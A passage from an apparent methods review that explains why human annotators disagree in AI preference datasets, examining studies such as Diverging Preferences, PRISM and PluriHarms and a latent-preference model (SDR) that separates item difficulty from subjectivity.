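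log-odds of picking A = default + attention × gap

The gap is now what an annotator would see after studying both responses thoroughly. Attention, which is zero or more, scales the gap's effect on the choice. The default covers habits such as favouring whichever response comes first. A 60–40 vote has log-odds of 0.41. With a default of zero, that could come from a gap of 0.41 and attention of 1, or a gap of 4.1 and attention of 0.1. It could also come from no gap and a default of 0.41.

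Xing proves that choices alone cannot show which of these is true. For any set of scores, some set of defaults reproduces the votes exactly. Repeats don't help, because they measure the same log-odds again. Even if a project knew how attentive its annotators were, the number of labels needed to find out which response is better would grow with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention would mean about 100 times as many labels. Giving annotators more time or better tools may be cheaper than hiring more of them.

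Evidence about how people reached their choice, such as response time, can help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Response times averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried a little, only 0.035 bits per judgement. Annotation platforms often record response times anyway, so collecting them takes little extra effort. But the result may not carry over to tasks such as judging a proof, where someone who never notices a flaw may also answer quickly.

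*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the two responses in a preference pair. Annotators who went back and forth between the responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with other annotators, while those who re-read were more likely to agree. Going back and forth probably reflects indecision, but annotators could be undecided either because the choice is close or because the difference between the responses is hard to see.

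### Patterns across several comparisons

Economists have a similar problem when they study choices between products. They call it *comparison difficulty* when two options differ in value but are hard to compare, and some try to detect it from patterns in choices across several pairs. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows that differences in taste can produce the same patterns.

In one snack experiment that Si analyses, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's and 58% favoured M&M's over Fruit Snacks. If everyone shared one set of scores, KitKat would be further ahead of Fruit Snacks than of M&M's, so it should have won more than 84% of the time. It won 61%. One explanation is that chocolate and fruit snacks are hard to compare. But the same figures arise if every person has a fixed ranking, as follows:

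| Share of people | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's |

Some patterns of choices rule out one of the explanations. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time, differences in taste cannot fully explain the result. If each person had a fixed ranking, at least 80% of people would put A above B and B above C, so at least 80% would pick A over C. Conversely, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, comparison difficulty alone cannot explain the result, but three equal groups with different rankings can.

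Si applied a test based on this reasoning to the snack data and to an experiment on how similar images look. In both, taste differences alone explained the results well, and better than comparison difficulty alone. The pooled votes therefore gave little reason to think the comparisons were hard, though they didn't show that the comparisons were easy.

The same caution applies to Xing's finding that the Chatbot Arena votes contain more circular patterns than chance would produce if each model had a single score. Uneven attention could cause these patterns, but Xing notes that pooling votes from different people and prompts could too. Tests like these also need at least three responses to the same prompt, compared with each other in pairs.

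### Why a stable answer can still be wrong

High self-agreement shows that an annotator has a settled answer, but that answer may be wrong. In the proof pair, the 40 people who overlooked the division by zero might well overlook it again next month. If they do, and the other 60 pick the sound proof both times, the covariance is 0.24. The covariance is also 0.24 for the kettle pair if 60 people always want the short response and 40 always want the long one.

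Differences in ability also produce persistent disagreement. Suppose 20 of the 100 annotators are mathematicians who always pick the sound proof and the other 80 guess. The vote is again 60 to 40 on average, and the covariance is 0.04, although everyone would accept the same answer as right. Sanders and colleagues list background knowledge among the likely reasons their annotators rated images differently. Saravanan and colleagues point out that persistent disagreement may reflect different readings of the task rather than different values.

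To separate mistakes from differences in taste, a project can show annotators relevant evidence and ask them again. For the proof pair, the evidence is the line that divides by zero. If the project also repeats the question without new evidence, there are four possible cases, depending on whether the annotator's label changes on the repeat and whether it changes after the evidence.

| | Answer changes after seeing the evidence | Answer does not change |
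| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable on repeat | Difficulty: the item misleads the annotator in the same way each time | Subjectivity, or a different reading of the instructions |
| Unstable on repeat | Difficulty or carelessness: the annotator was guessing or slipped | No preference, or an annotator who is not reading the items |

Unstable answers often change without any evidence, so the project needs a comparison group that sees the item again with nothing added. The bottom row depends on whether the evidence makes people settle on the answer it supports. The evidence should be a fact that annotators can check, because people may switch out of politeness if it is just the researcher's argument for one response. A project can estimate how often this happens by adding a true but unimportant remark, such as the word count of each response, to some taste items and counting how many people switch.

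The table suggests a cause but doesn't prove it. Someone who can't follow the algebra may stick to the flawed proof after seeing the error, which would look like a difference in taste. The test also takes a lot of work, because an expert has to find the evidence first, so it makes sense for a sample of contested items, especially those with high self-agreement.

### What the additions cost

**Annotator identifiers** are the easiest addition. A random code stored with each label is enough to link an annotator's answers, which the project can't do without one. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, because a long series of answers on politics or health can reveal who someone is even without a name.

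Recording who gave each label provides some of the benefit of repeats without showing anyone the same item twice. Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kinds of estimator cannot use anonymous votes to measure how score gaps vary between people. They show how to estimate that variation from pairs of labels by the same person, even on different items. A model trained on these pairs predicts how likely one person is to give any two answers, and the project then applies it to a pair in which both items are the same. This works only if the model's predictions are accurate for such pairs, which may never have appeared in its training data.

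O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show how much linking each person's answers can change a conclusion. People often seem more cautious when they choose between two gambles than when they state what each is worth, and many researchers have concluded that preferences are unstable. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that stable preferences can produce the same result if answers are noisy and people differ. Using only the totals from 424 experiments, they could reject stable preferences in 12%. They then linked each person's choices to that person's valuations, sorted the same data into 84 groups, and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the groups. Both analyses assumed that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, so that assumption doesn't explain the difference.

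**Overlapping assignments and repeats** require extra labels, but only for a random subset of items. A project that plans to label 10,000 preference pairs once each could choose 500 at random, have two more annotators label each of them, and show each one again to its original annotator some weeks later. That adds 1,500 labels, or 15%, and measures self-agreement to within about 4.5 percentage points. The project should assign these items to annotators at random. If mathematicians label all the proofs and other people label everything else, the project can't tell whether differences in the labels come from the annotators or the items.

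**Rating every option** lets annotators record that several answers are good. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), mental healthcare experts rated each of five answers to a question from 0 to 100 for validity. The interface randomised the order of the answers and the starting position of each slider to avoid biasing the ratings. This takes five judgements per question, instead of one for a forced choice. People also use scales differently, so one expert's 70 may be another's 90.

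**Written reasons** can show what kind of claim an annotator is making. An annotator who writes "more accurate" is making a claim about the flawed proof that someone can check, while one who writes "shorter" is stating a preference. But reasons take time to write, and people may make them up after choosing. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, annotators picked a reason from a short list, which is quicker. Whether they gave the same reason was only weakly related to whether they agreed (p = 0.055).

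**Checkable items** measure ability and care separately from taste. Sanders and colleagues expected genuine disagreement about their images, so they screened annotators for clear mistakes rather than for how closely they matched a reference. Such mistakes included rating a completely black image above 5% or giving a low rating to an image with text that named the event. Writing these items takes work, and skill on them may not carry over to harder ones.

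A project can sometimes check annotators without knowing the right answer to any single item. Ghafouri and colleagues used pairs of prompts where one was clearly a more harmful version of the other. People may reasonably disagree about how harmful each prompt is, but nobody should rate the worse one as much less harmful. One annotator rated the harm of a mild description of animal abuse at 100 and that of a more graphic version at 6. Ghafouri and colleagues count a reversal of more than 15 points as a non-attitude. A single reversal could also be a slip, so it is safer to look for annotators who make them repeatedly.

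### Letting annotators accept several responses

A forced choice also hides that an annotator may find more than one response good enough. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 20 participants in Malaysia. Three language models responded to prompts on topics from Malaysian online discussions, including religion, language and work. Three participants judged the responses to each prompt. They marked each response as acceptable or not, with a short written reason, and could accept all, some or none.

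On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three participants. A project that kept only the most widely accepted response to each of these prompts would have discarded at least one other with majority support. On 44 prompts, responses tied for most accepted, so the choice of winner was arbitrary. On a prompt about the use of Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business practice.

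Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each participant had accepted each response with a 65% chance, regardless of what it contained, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses, close to the 79% observed. A stricter test also gives a result roughly in line with chance: all three participants accepted at least two responses on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance. The 79% therefore mostly reflects how readily people accepted responses, and is little evidence that particular responses appealed to people with different perspectives.

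Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance. Participants who accepted more responses were no less likely to side with the majority (the correlation was −0.09), but the final analysis included only 20 of the 44 people selected, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The instructions may also have encouraged acceptance by telling participants that there was no single correct answer and that disagreement was expected. The researchers describe the study as a test of whether the problem can occur, not an estimate of how common it is in Malaysia.

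Someone who accepts two responses may still prefer one of them, so a project that trains a reward model could ask annotators both which responses are acceptable and which is best. For the kettle pair, most people would probably accept both responses but disagree about which is best, which suggests a difference in taste. If an annotator rejects the sound proof and accepts the flawed one, the project has good reason to check for a mistake.

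## What lies behind disagreement in real preference data

Few preference datasets deliberately have annotators rate the same item more than once, so researchers studying why annotators disagreed usually have to use labels collected for another purpose. Some read a sample of items that annotators disagreed on and judge why. The main study of this kind concluded that most disagreement reflects taste. Others look for items that the same annotator happened to rate more than once, and the main study of these repeats concluded that many answers do not reflect a preference at all.

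### Reading a sample of contested pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. They picked one or called a tie, and said whether their preference was significant or slight. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response separately, so Zhang and colleagues took the difference between an annotator's two helpfulness scores as the preference, counting 1 point as slight and 2 or more as significant. They also put back the high-disagreement samples that NVIDIA had removed, which gave them about 12,000 pairs.

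The researchers selected pairs on which annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding those where every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. This left 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The total share of pairs with disagreement is higher because the filter excludes mild disagreements. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

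Zhang and colleagues read 100 of the selected pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then coded 50 more pairs from each dataset to see how well they agreed. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
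| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and received one response of 356 words and another of 53. Another prompt, which could be read in several ways, asked the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response the model described itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a server's command prompt and waited for input.

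The refusal rows differ sharply between the datasets, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from a collection meant to test harmlessness. A project with different prompts should therefore expect a different mix of causes.

Agreement between the coders was moderate. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when two coders had to list exactly the same set of causes to count as agreeing. A measure that gives credit for partial overlap was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively. The coders clearly agreed more than they would by chance, but a second reader would often explain a given pair differently.

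### Whether most of the disagreement is taste

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotator errors, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75% of them. The table supports this less strongly than it first appears to, because the scheme has no code for an annotator who misread a response or clicked at random. Its last row covers only errors in the responses, such as false statements. Almost any two responses differ in length or layout, so a coder looking for a reason behind a careless vote will usually find a difference that makes the vote look like a matter of taste.

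The study also lacks a comparison group. If 40% of all pairs in a dataset differed noticeably in length, coders would find a length difference in about 40% of contested pairs even if length had no effect on anyone's vote. To show that length divides people, the coders would also have to read a sample of uncontested pairs and find length differences less often there.

The causes also overlap, which is a smaller problem. The percentages add up to about 160%, so an average pair has about 1.6 causes, and a pair with both a length difference and a false statement appears in two rows. The share of pairs with no coded error, which is 86% in MultiPref and 76% in HelpSteer2, avoids this double counting.

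These shares are probably too high. When an error splits annotators, some of them have overlooked it, and a coder can too. A coder who missed the division by zero in the proof pair would record only a difference in length or format. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can be hard to detect. But the conclusion would be reversed only if errors were present in more than half of the selected pairs. For that, the coders would have to have missed over 52% of the errors in HelpSteer2 and over 72% in MultiPref. The first figure is conceivable if many prompts were technical, but the second seems unlikely. Sampling error matters less. If the frequencies rest on 100 pairs per dataset, the 95% ranges for the share with errors are roughly 17–33% for HelpSteer2 and 8–22% for MultiPref.

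One of the published examples shows how an annotator's error can be filed under another category of disagreement. A user asks, in garbled spelling, for three times nine minus seven. One response says that the expression can't be evaluated, and the other offers an interpretation. Zhang and colleagues file the pair under refusals, but the question has an answer, 20, and an annotator who accepted the refusal may have failed to decode the spelling.

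Some of the remaining causes are not matters of taste either. When a prompt has several valid readings, annotators may disagree only because they don't know what the user wanted. When they disagree about a refusal, a written policy would at least specify which response the developer wants. The four style rows are the most likely to reflect subjective disagreement, although annotators can also prefer longer responses because they treat length as a sign of quality.

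Coders can also record only the reasons they can name. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models predicted real judgements, such as which papers a conference accepted. They compared models trained on the full text with models that relied on written criteria. The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in a group of fields that included creative writing and peer review. AI systems wrote and applied these criteria, so human coders might do better or worse. Still, someone reading two poems may attribute a disagreement to length because length is easy to name. Asking the annotators themselves, as the ToxiREX project did, would reduce guesswork.

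### Looking for repeats in existing data

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for annotators who had rated the same thing, or nearly the same thing, more than once. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people conversed with 21 language models and scored the responses from 1 to 100 on a slider that did not show the number. For *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were. They did not rate responses, so this dataset is further from the usual preference task.

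To find similar items, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers and compared the lists with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and lower for texts that differ in meaning. They set the threshold for similarity at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. They called an annotator's ratings of two similar items inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

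Both rates probably overstate how often people change their minds. The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. The researchers' breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt that they also considered worse. The annotators in these cases had noticed a real difference, and excluding these cases lowers the rate to about 20%.

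In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical responses. A robustness check at the same threshold gives a very different rate of 55%, based on 43,933 pairs instead of 683. The rate there hardly changes as the threshold moves from 0.6 to 1, which is odd because people should score identical items more alike than loosely related ones.

The most likely explanation is that the check matched prompts but not responses. PRISM participants saw up to four responses to each opening prompt, which makes up to six pairs per conversation and about 48,000 in all. People are supposed to score different responses differently, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports a median gap of 52 points between a participant's highest and lowest scores for the same opening prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues also state that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar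 pairs. That figure fits the larger count and probably has the same flaw.

The three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that ask for the same thing in different words provide better evidence. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Differences of more than 30 points were more common for the reactor prompts (24%) than for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs (5%). The average score also fell from 79.6 to 64.7 between the two reactor prompts, so the wording affected the group, not just a few erratic people. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and someone could reasonably find one reactor request more dangerous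 than the other.

### Preferences that depend on the moment

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret large differences between equivalent prompts as a sign of constructed preferences, which people form on the spot. Psychologists have found, for example, that people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. They may also choose A over B but then assign B a higher number.

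Scores like these still carry some information, as with the two ratings of the response about Kanye West. But the wording, the order of the items or the last thing the annotator read can determine which consideration the annotator weighs most heavily. A reward model trained on such scores may learn the effect of the wording along with the preference.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the form of the question matters. The researchers brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had each talk to four models at once, then rate the four conversations and rank the models. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance, so the participants clearly had preferences. But in nearly a third of trials, the two questions produced different favourites within one sitting. Some of these cases were probably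 near-ties or slips.

### The 44 identical repeats

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, response and model were the same. They classified each of the 44 remaining pairs, which had differences of 15 to 90 points.

| Classification | Cases | Mean difference in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 |
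| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 |

A measurement artefact is a rating that suggests the annotator misunderstood the task or did not read the response. In one case, the model only repeated the user's question, and the annotator scored this response twice, giving it 47 points one time and 1 point the other.

The 57% is a share of only the inconsistent repeats, so it does not measure how common non-attitudes are. The original PRISM paper examined every case where a participant scored identical responses to the same opening prompt. By coincidence, there were also 44 of these. The median difference between a participant's scores was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. When different participants scored the same response to the same prompt, the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 35.4 points. This suggests that people differ from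 each other far more than from themselves, but participants generally saw the identical responses side by side, so the small differences mostly reflect how precisely people can place a slider.

Many of the repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues classified may also have been shown side by side. After the opening turn, PRISM participants scored two responses from the same model at a time, and the two could be identical. One of the 44 cases is a response to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." A participant is unlikely to have typed this in two separate conversations and got the same long response both times. If both copies were on the screen together, its scores of 100 and 50 do not show an opinion changing over time. Four of the nine published examples from PRISM include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some participants may have scored one copy and left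 the other alone, which would make these cases artefacts of the interface rather than non-attitudes.

The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' view of what people could care about. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual questions, but none of the 18 other cases. They take this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but they classified the cases partly by type of content, so the pattern follows largely from their method.

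Carelessness could explain many of the same cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, and that it varies with content and wording. This reply has some force for the reactor prompts, where the average shifted, but less for a single odd score on a greeting, since someone can pass an attention check and then stop paying attention. The distinction matters little in these cases for a project that trains a reward model, because neither a careless score nor a non-attitude is evidence of what the annotator wants. The project can leave greetings out.

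### What dropping inconsistent annotators does

The most striking result in the paper is that dropping the more inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Repeats play no part in this calculation. Ghafouri and colleagues instead had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept the themes on which all three agreed. For each annotator and theme, they then calculated:

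inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / variance expected for random sets of that annotator's scores

A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose two annotators score the harmfulness of five prompts about self-harm, which range from a question about warning signs to a request for instructions. One judges by topic and gives 90, 90, 95, 90 and 95. The other judges each request on its details and gives 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95. Both would give the same scores again next month, but the second annotator's much higher ratio makes them look inconsistent.

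This would also explain why Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators with lower ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average harm score. People who judge by topic will score even mild questions on a serious topic as harmful, so they will have both low ratios and high averages. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude instead that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness. If these annotators are judging by topic, the filter wrongly removes people with a different standard, just as agreement thresholds wrongly remove minority tastes.

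The 18.6% also includes some chance variation. To get the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. In an appendix, they report that 17 prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Dropping a random half would be a useful comparison, since prompts near the cutoff can change verdict whoever votes. The result shows that the choice of annotators matters for safety labels, but a project should not use the ratio to decide whom to remove. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on it would improve a reward model.

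They also found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio among 97 annotators. The ratios formed a continuous range, with no separate group of bad annotators.

### Experts who apply different standards

Repeated labels cannot show whether annotators understand a criterion such as "helpful" differently. To find out, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical checks for questions that work differently in different groups.

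Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, used interviews with experts. Three certified psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They rated eight qualities from 1 to 5, after a 90-minute session practising with the scales together. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed about all the topics. Disagreement was greatest on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and smallest on those about ADHD, but the difference was only about 0.14 points.

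Reliability was lowest for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response conveys the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 and explained in an interview that a response deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. They disagreed because they applied different standards, not because either had made a mistake, and asking a crowd of less qualified annotators would not have resolved the disagreement.

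Jafari and colleagues call this disagreement irreducible. The underlying dispute about what AI should do may be irreducible, but an instruction on whether a response must include the reminder would have removed much of the difference in scores. Whether to add that instruction depends on what the developer wants, as with an instruction to prefer short responses in the kettle pair.

The study is less informative about the other seven qualities. No psychiatrist scored the same response twice, so a good deal of the low reliability could come from each psychiatrist being inconsistent. Jafari and colleagues also describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but take one psychiatrist's high scores for harm to mean that this psychiatrist saw more harm. If the psychiatrists were unsure which way the harm scale ran, some of their disagreement about harm came from misreading the scale.

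Scores also make disagreement look larger than comparisons would. A psychiatrist who scores every response one point lower than a colleague does would still pick the same response from a pair.

### Changes in the annotator's state

An annotator's answers may also depend on their condition while they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could change which responses annotators prefer. They have not measured this effect, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from comparing responses. But the same people may do both kinds of work, so strain from one could carry over to the other.

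One extension of the Bradley–Terry model lets each response's score depend on the annotator's state. Suppose annotators prefer a frank response to a comforting one 70% of the time when rested, but only 40% of the time under strain. If they give three quarters of their labels under strain, the frank response gets 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 40% = 47.5% of the votes and loses. Collecting more labels in the same conditions will not change this. Changes of state average out only if they push annotators in different directions, for example if some are tired and others are bored.

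Asking an annotator to label the same item twice won't reveal the effect of strain if they are under strain both times, because their answer will look stable. A project can record how long each person has been working and what they labelled beforehand, and assign items at random to different points in a shift. It can then check whether the same people choose differently early and late in the shift.

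### Where the two approaches agree and conflict

Zhang and colleagues found that taste influenced over 75% of disagreements, while Ghafouri and colleagues found that non-attitudes made up 57% of inconsistent repeats. Both can be true because the studies selected nearly opposite cases, and neither percentage applies to all the disagreement in a dataset. Zhang and colleagues left out the pairs on which everyone's preference was weak. Ghafouri and colleagues classified only answers that had changed, and 26 of their 44 cases were greetings, similar exchanges or factual questions.

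The two studies conflict over what a reader can infer from an item. Zhang and colleagues treat a visible difference between responses as a likely reason for a split, while Ghafouri and colleagues treat the lack of a visible reason as evidence that no preference exists. One annotator gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure hunt. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because the response has no evident fault. But the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' study was how much detail people want, which can matter on a factual question too. If annotators split over a warm greeting and a curt one, a coder could attribute the split to aesthetic taste even if the annotators had all picked at random. Asking the annotators again is a better test than inferring a preference, or the lack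 of one, from the item, because someone who picks the warm greeting every time does have a preference, however trivial.

Other results from the same datasets indicate that some differences between people are stable. *PluriHarms* reports that predictions tailored to individual annotators were more accurate than those based on the consensus, which would be hard to explain if the annotators differed only by chance. In PRISM-X, the researchers trained a personal model on each participant's 2023 ratings and a pooled model on everyone's. Two years later, participants chose the personal model's opening response in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%, with two other models sharing the rest. This advantage is small and of borderline statistical significance. It could mean that people mostly want the same things, or that the training method captured little of what makes them different.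 92% of participants agreed that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences, so people's general principles may be steadier than their scores for particular responses.

Together, the studies make it unlikely that a single cause explains most disagreement. At least a substantial minority of strongly contested pairs include a response with errors. More of them include responses that differ in style, though nobody has shown how often style decided the votes. An unknown share of votes would change if the annotator saw the pair again. A project can estimate these shares for its own data by having coders read contested and uncontested pairs without knowing the votes, then showing those same contested pairs to the original annotators again. For a dataset the size of MultiPref, repeating 200 contested pairs with all four annotators would take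 800 extra labels, or 2% of the total.

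## A model that gives annotators latent preferences

Showing annotators an item twice, or asking them to reconsider, requires extra labels. A project can also look for differences in taste in the labels it already has, if it recorded who gave each one and had several annotators label the same items. Jin and Zhu built a statistical model for this, called Subjectivity-and-Difficulty Response (SDR). It treats every label as the outcome of two stages. First, the annotator's tastes and the item's features produce the annotator's own answer. Then the annotator either reports that answer or fails to, depending on their ability and the item's difficulty. Jin is also the lead author of a survey that describes SDR as the first quality-control model to separate difficulty from subjectivity.

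### How tastes show up across items

Annotators who prefer the short response about descaling a kettle will probably prefer short responses to other questions too, so differences in taste lead the same annotators to disagree with each other on many items. Mistakes on hard items are more scattered, because someone who misses the error in one proof may catch the error in the next.

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators share one taste and the other 40 have the opposite taste. They label two items, each with options A and B. The first is objective but hard. A is right, and every annotator has a 60% chance of choosing it. The second is easy and depends on taste. The 60 prefer A, the 40 prefer B, and each annotator chooses the option they prefer 95% of the time.

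| | The 60 choose A | The 40 choose A | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard objective item | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Easy taste item | 95% | 5% | 59% |

The last figure is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. A 60–40 vote and a 59–41 vote are practically indistinguishable, and average agreement doesn't separate the two kinds of item either, since two annotators picked at random agree about 52% of the time on both. The difference appears only when agreement is measured separately within and between groups. On easy taste items, two members of the same group agree 90.5% of the time and members of different groups 9.5%. On hard objective items, both figures are 52%.

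The model has to infer which group each annotator belongs to. It can't do this from one item, because sorting annotators by their answers would produce two unanimous groups on any item. It needs other items on which the same people divide in the same way. Each easy taste item is strong evidence, since a member of the 60 is 19 times as likely to choose A as a member of the 40. Three answers that all fit one taste multiply the odds that the annotator has that taste by 19³, or 6,859.

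SDR can therefore also miss real differences in taste. If annotators split on an item in a way that appears nowhere else in the data, the split looks like random error. Repeated labels from the same annotators would reveal the stable preference, but SDR doesn't use repeats.

Jin and Zhu illustrate the idea with two real tasks. In one, annotators judged whether two descriptions referred to the same product, and in the other, whether a picture contained something related to fashion. They calculated how often each pair of annotators agreed on the items both had labelled, then sorted the annotators to put similar ones next to each other. Three blocks of like-minded annotators appeared in the fashion task and none in the product task.

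The blocks are weaker evidence than they look, because they may partly reflect which annotators happened to label the same pictures. In the fashion data, each of the 3,837 pictures has three labels, from a pool of 199 annotators, so at least 40% of the pairs of annotators had no picture in common. Jin and Zhu gave these pairs a similarity of almost zero.

### The first stage: from tastes to an own answer

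In SDR, all annotators share a small set of *preferences*, but each has a personal mix of them. This mix, the annotator's *latent preference factor*, can't be observed directly, so the model infers it from their answers.

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| i, j, k, m | An annotator, an item, an answer option and a preference |
| K, M | The number of options and the number of preferences |
| φᵢₘ | The share of preference m in annotator i's mix |
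| zᵢⱼ | The preference that annotator i applies to item j |
| uₘₖ | The weight of preference m for option k |
| vⱼₖ | The feature of item j that goes with option k |
| lᵢⱼ | Annotator i's own answer to item j |
| eᵢ, dⱼ | Annotator i's ability and item j's difficulty |
| yᵢⱼ | The label that annotator i records for item j |

When annotator i meets item j, the model first picks one preference, zᵢⱼ, with the probabilities in the annotator's mix. Someone with a mix of 80% and 20% applies the first preference to about four items in five. The preference and the item's features then give the probability of each own answer:

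P(lᵢⱼ = k, given preference m) = exp(uₘₖ × vⱼₖ) / (the sum of exp(uₘₖ × vⱼₖ) over all K options)

This formula is a *soft-max*. It turns a list of numbers, one for each option, into probabilities that add up to 1, with higher numbers getting higher probabilities.

Suppose there are two preferences. The first has a weight of 2 for option A and 0 for option B, and the second reverses these weights. The item's features determine whether the two preferences lead to the same answer.

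| Item's features for A and B | First preference leads to A | Second preference leads to A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 95% | 5% |
| 1.5 and −1.5 | 95% | 95% |
| 0 and 0 | 50% | 50% |

The first row shows a matter of taste, and the second shows an item on which everyone's own answer is nearly always A. In the third row, neither preference favours either option. The weights and features have no predefined meaning. They are the numbers that best reproduce the labels, so a person has to look at the items afterwards to see whether a preference concerns length, tone or something else.

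### The second stage: reporting the own answer

The annotator records their own answer with this probability:

fᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(eᵢ − dⱼ)))

If ability equals difficulty, the annotator has a 50% chance of giving their own answer. The chance is 90% when ability is 2.2 higher and 10% when it is 2.2 lower. An annotator who misses their own answer picks each of the other K − 1 options with equal probability. A labelling project resembles a test whose correct answers nobody knows yet. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula for this chance comes from test theory, where it is called the Rasch model.

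With two options, GLAD normally keeps this chance above 50%. SDR subtracts difficulty from ability, so the chance can fall towards zero. This lets SDR account for cases such as a proof whose error misleads most competent readers.

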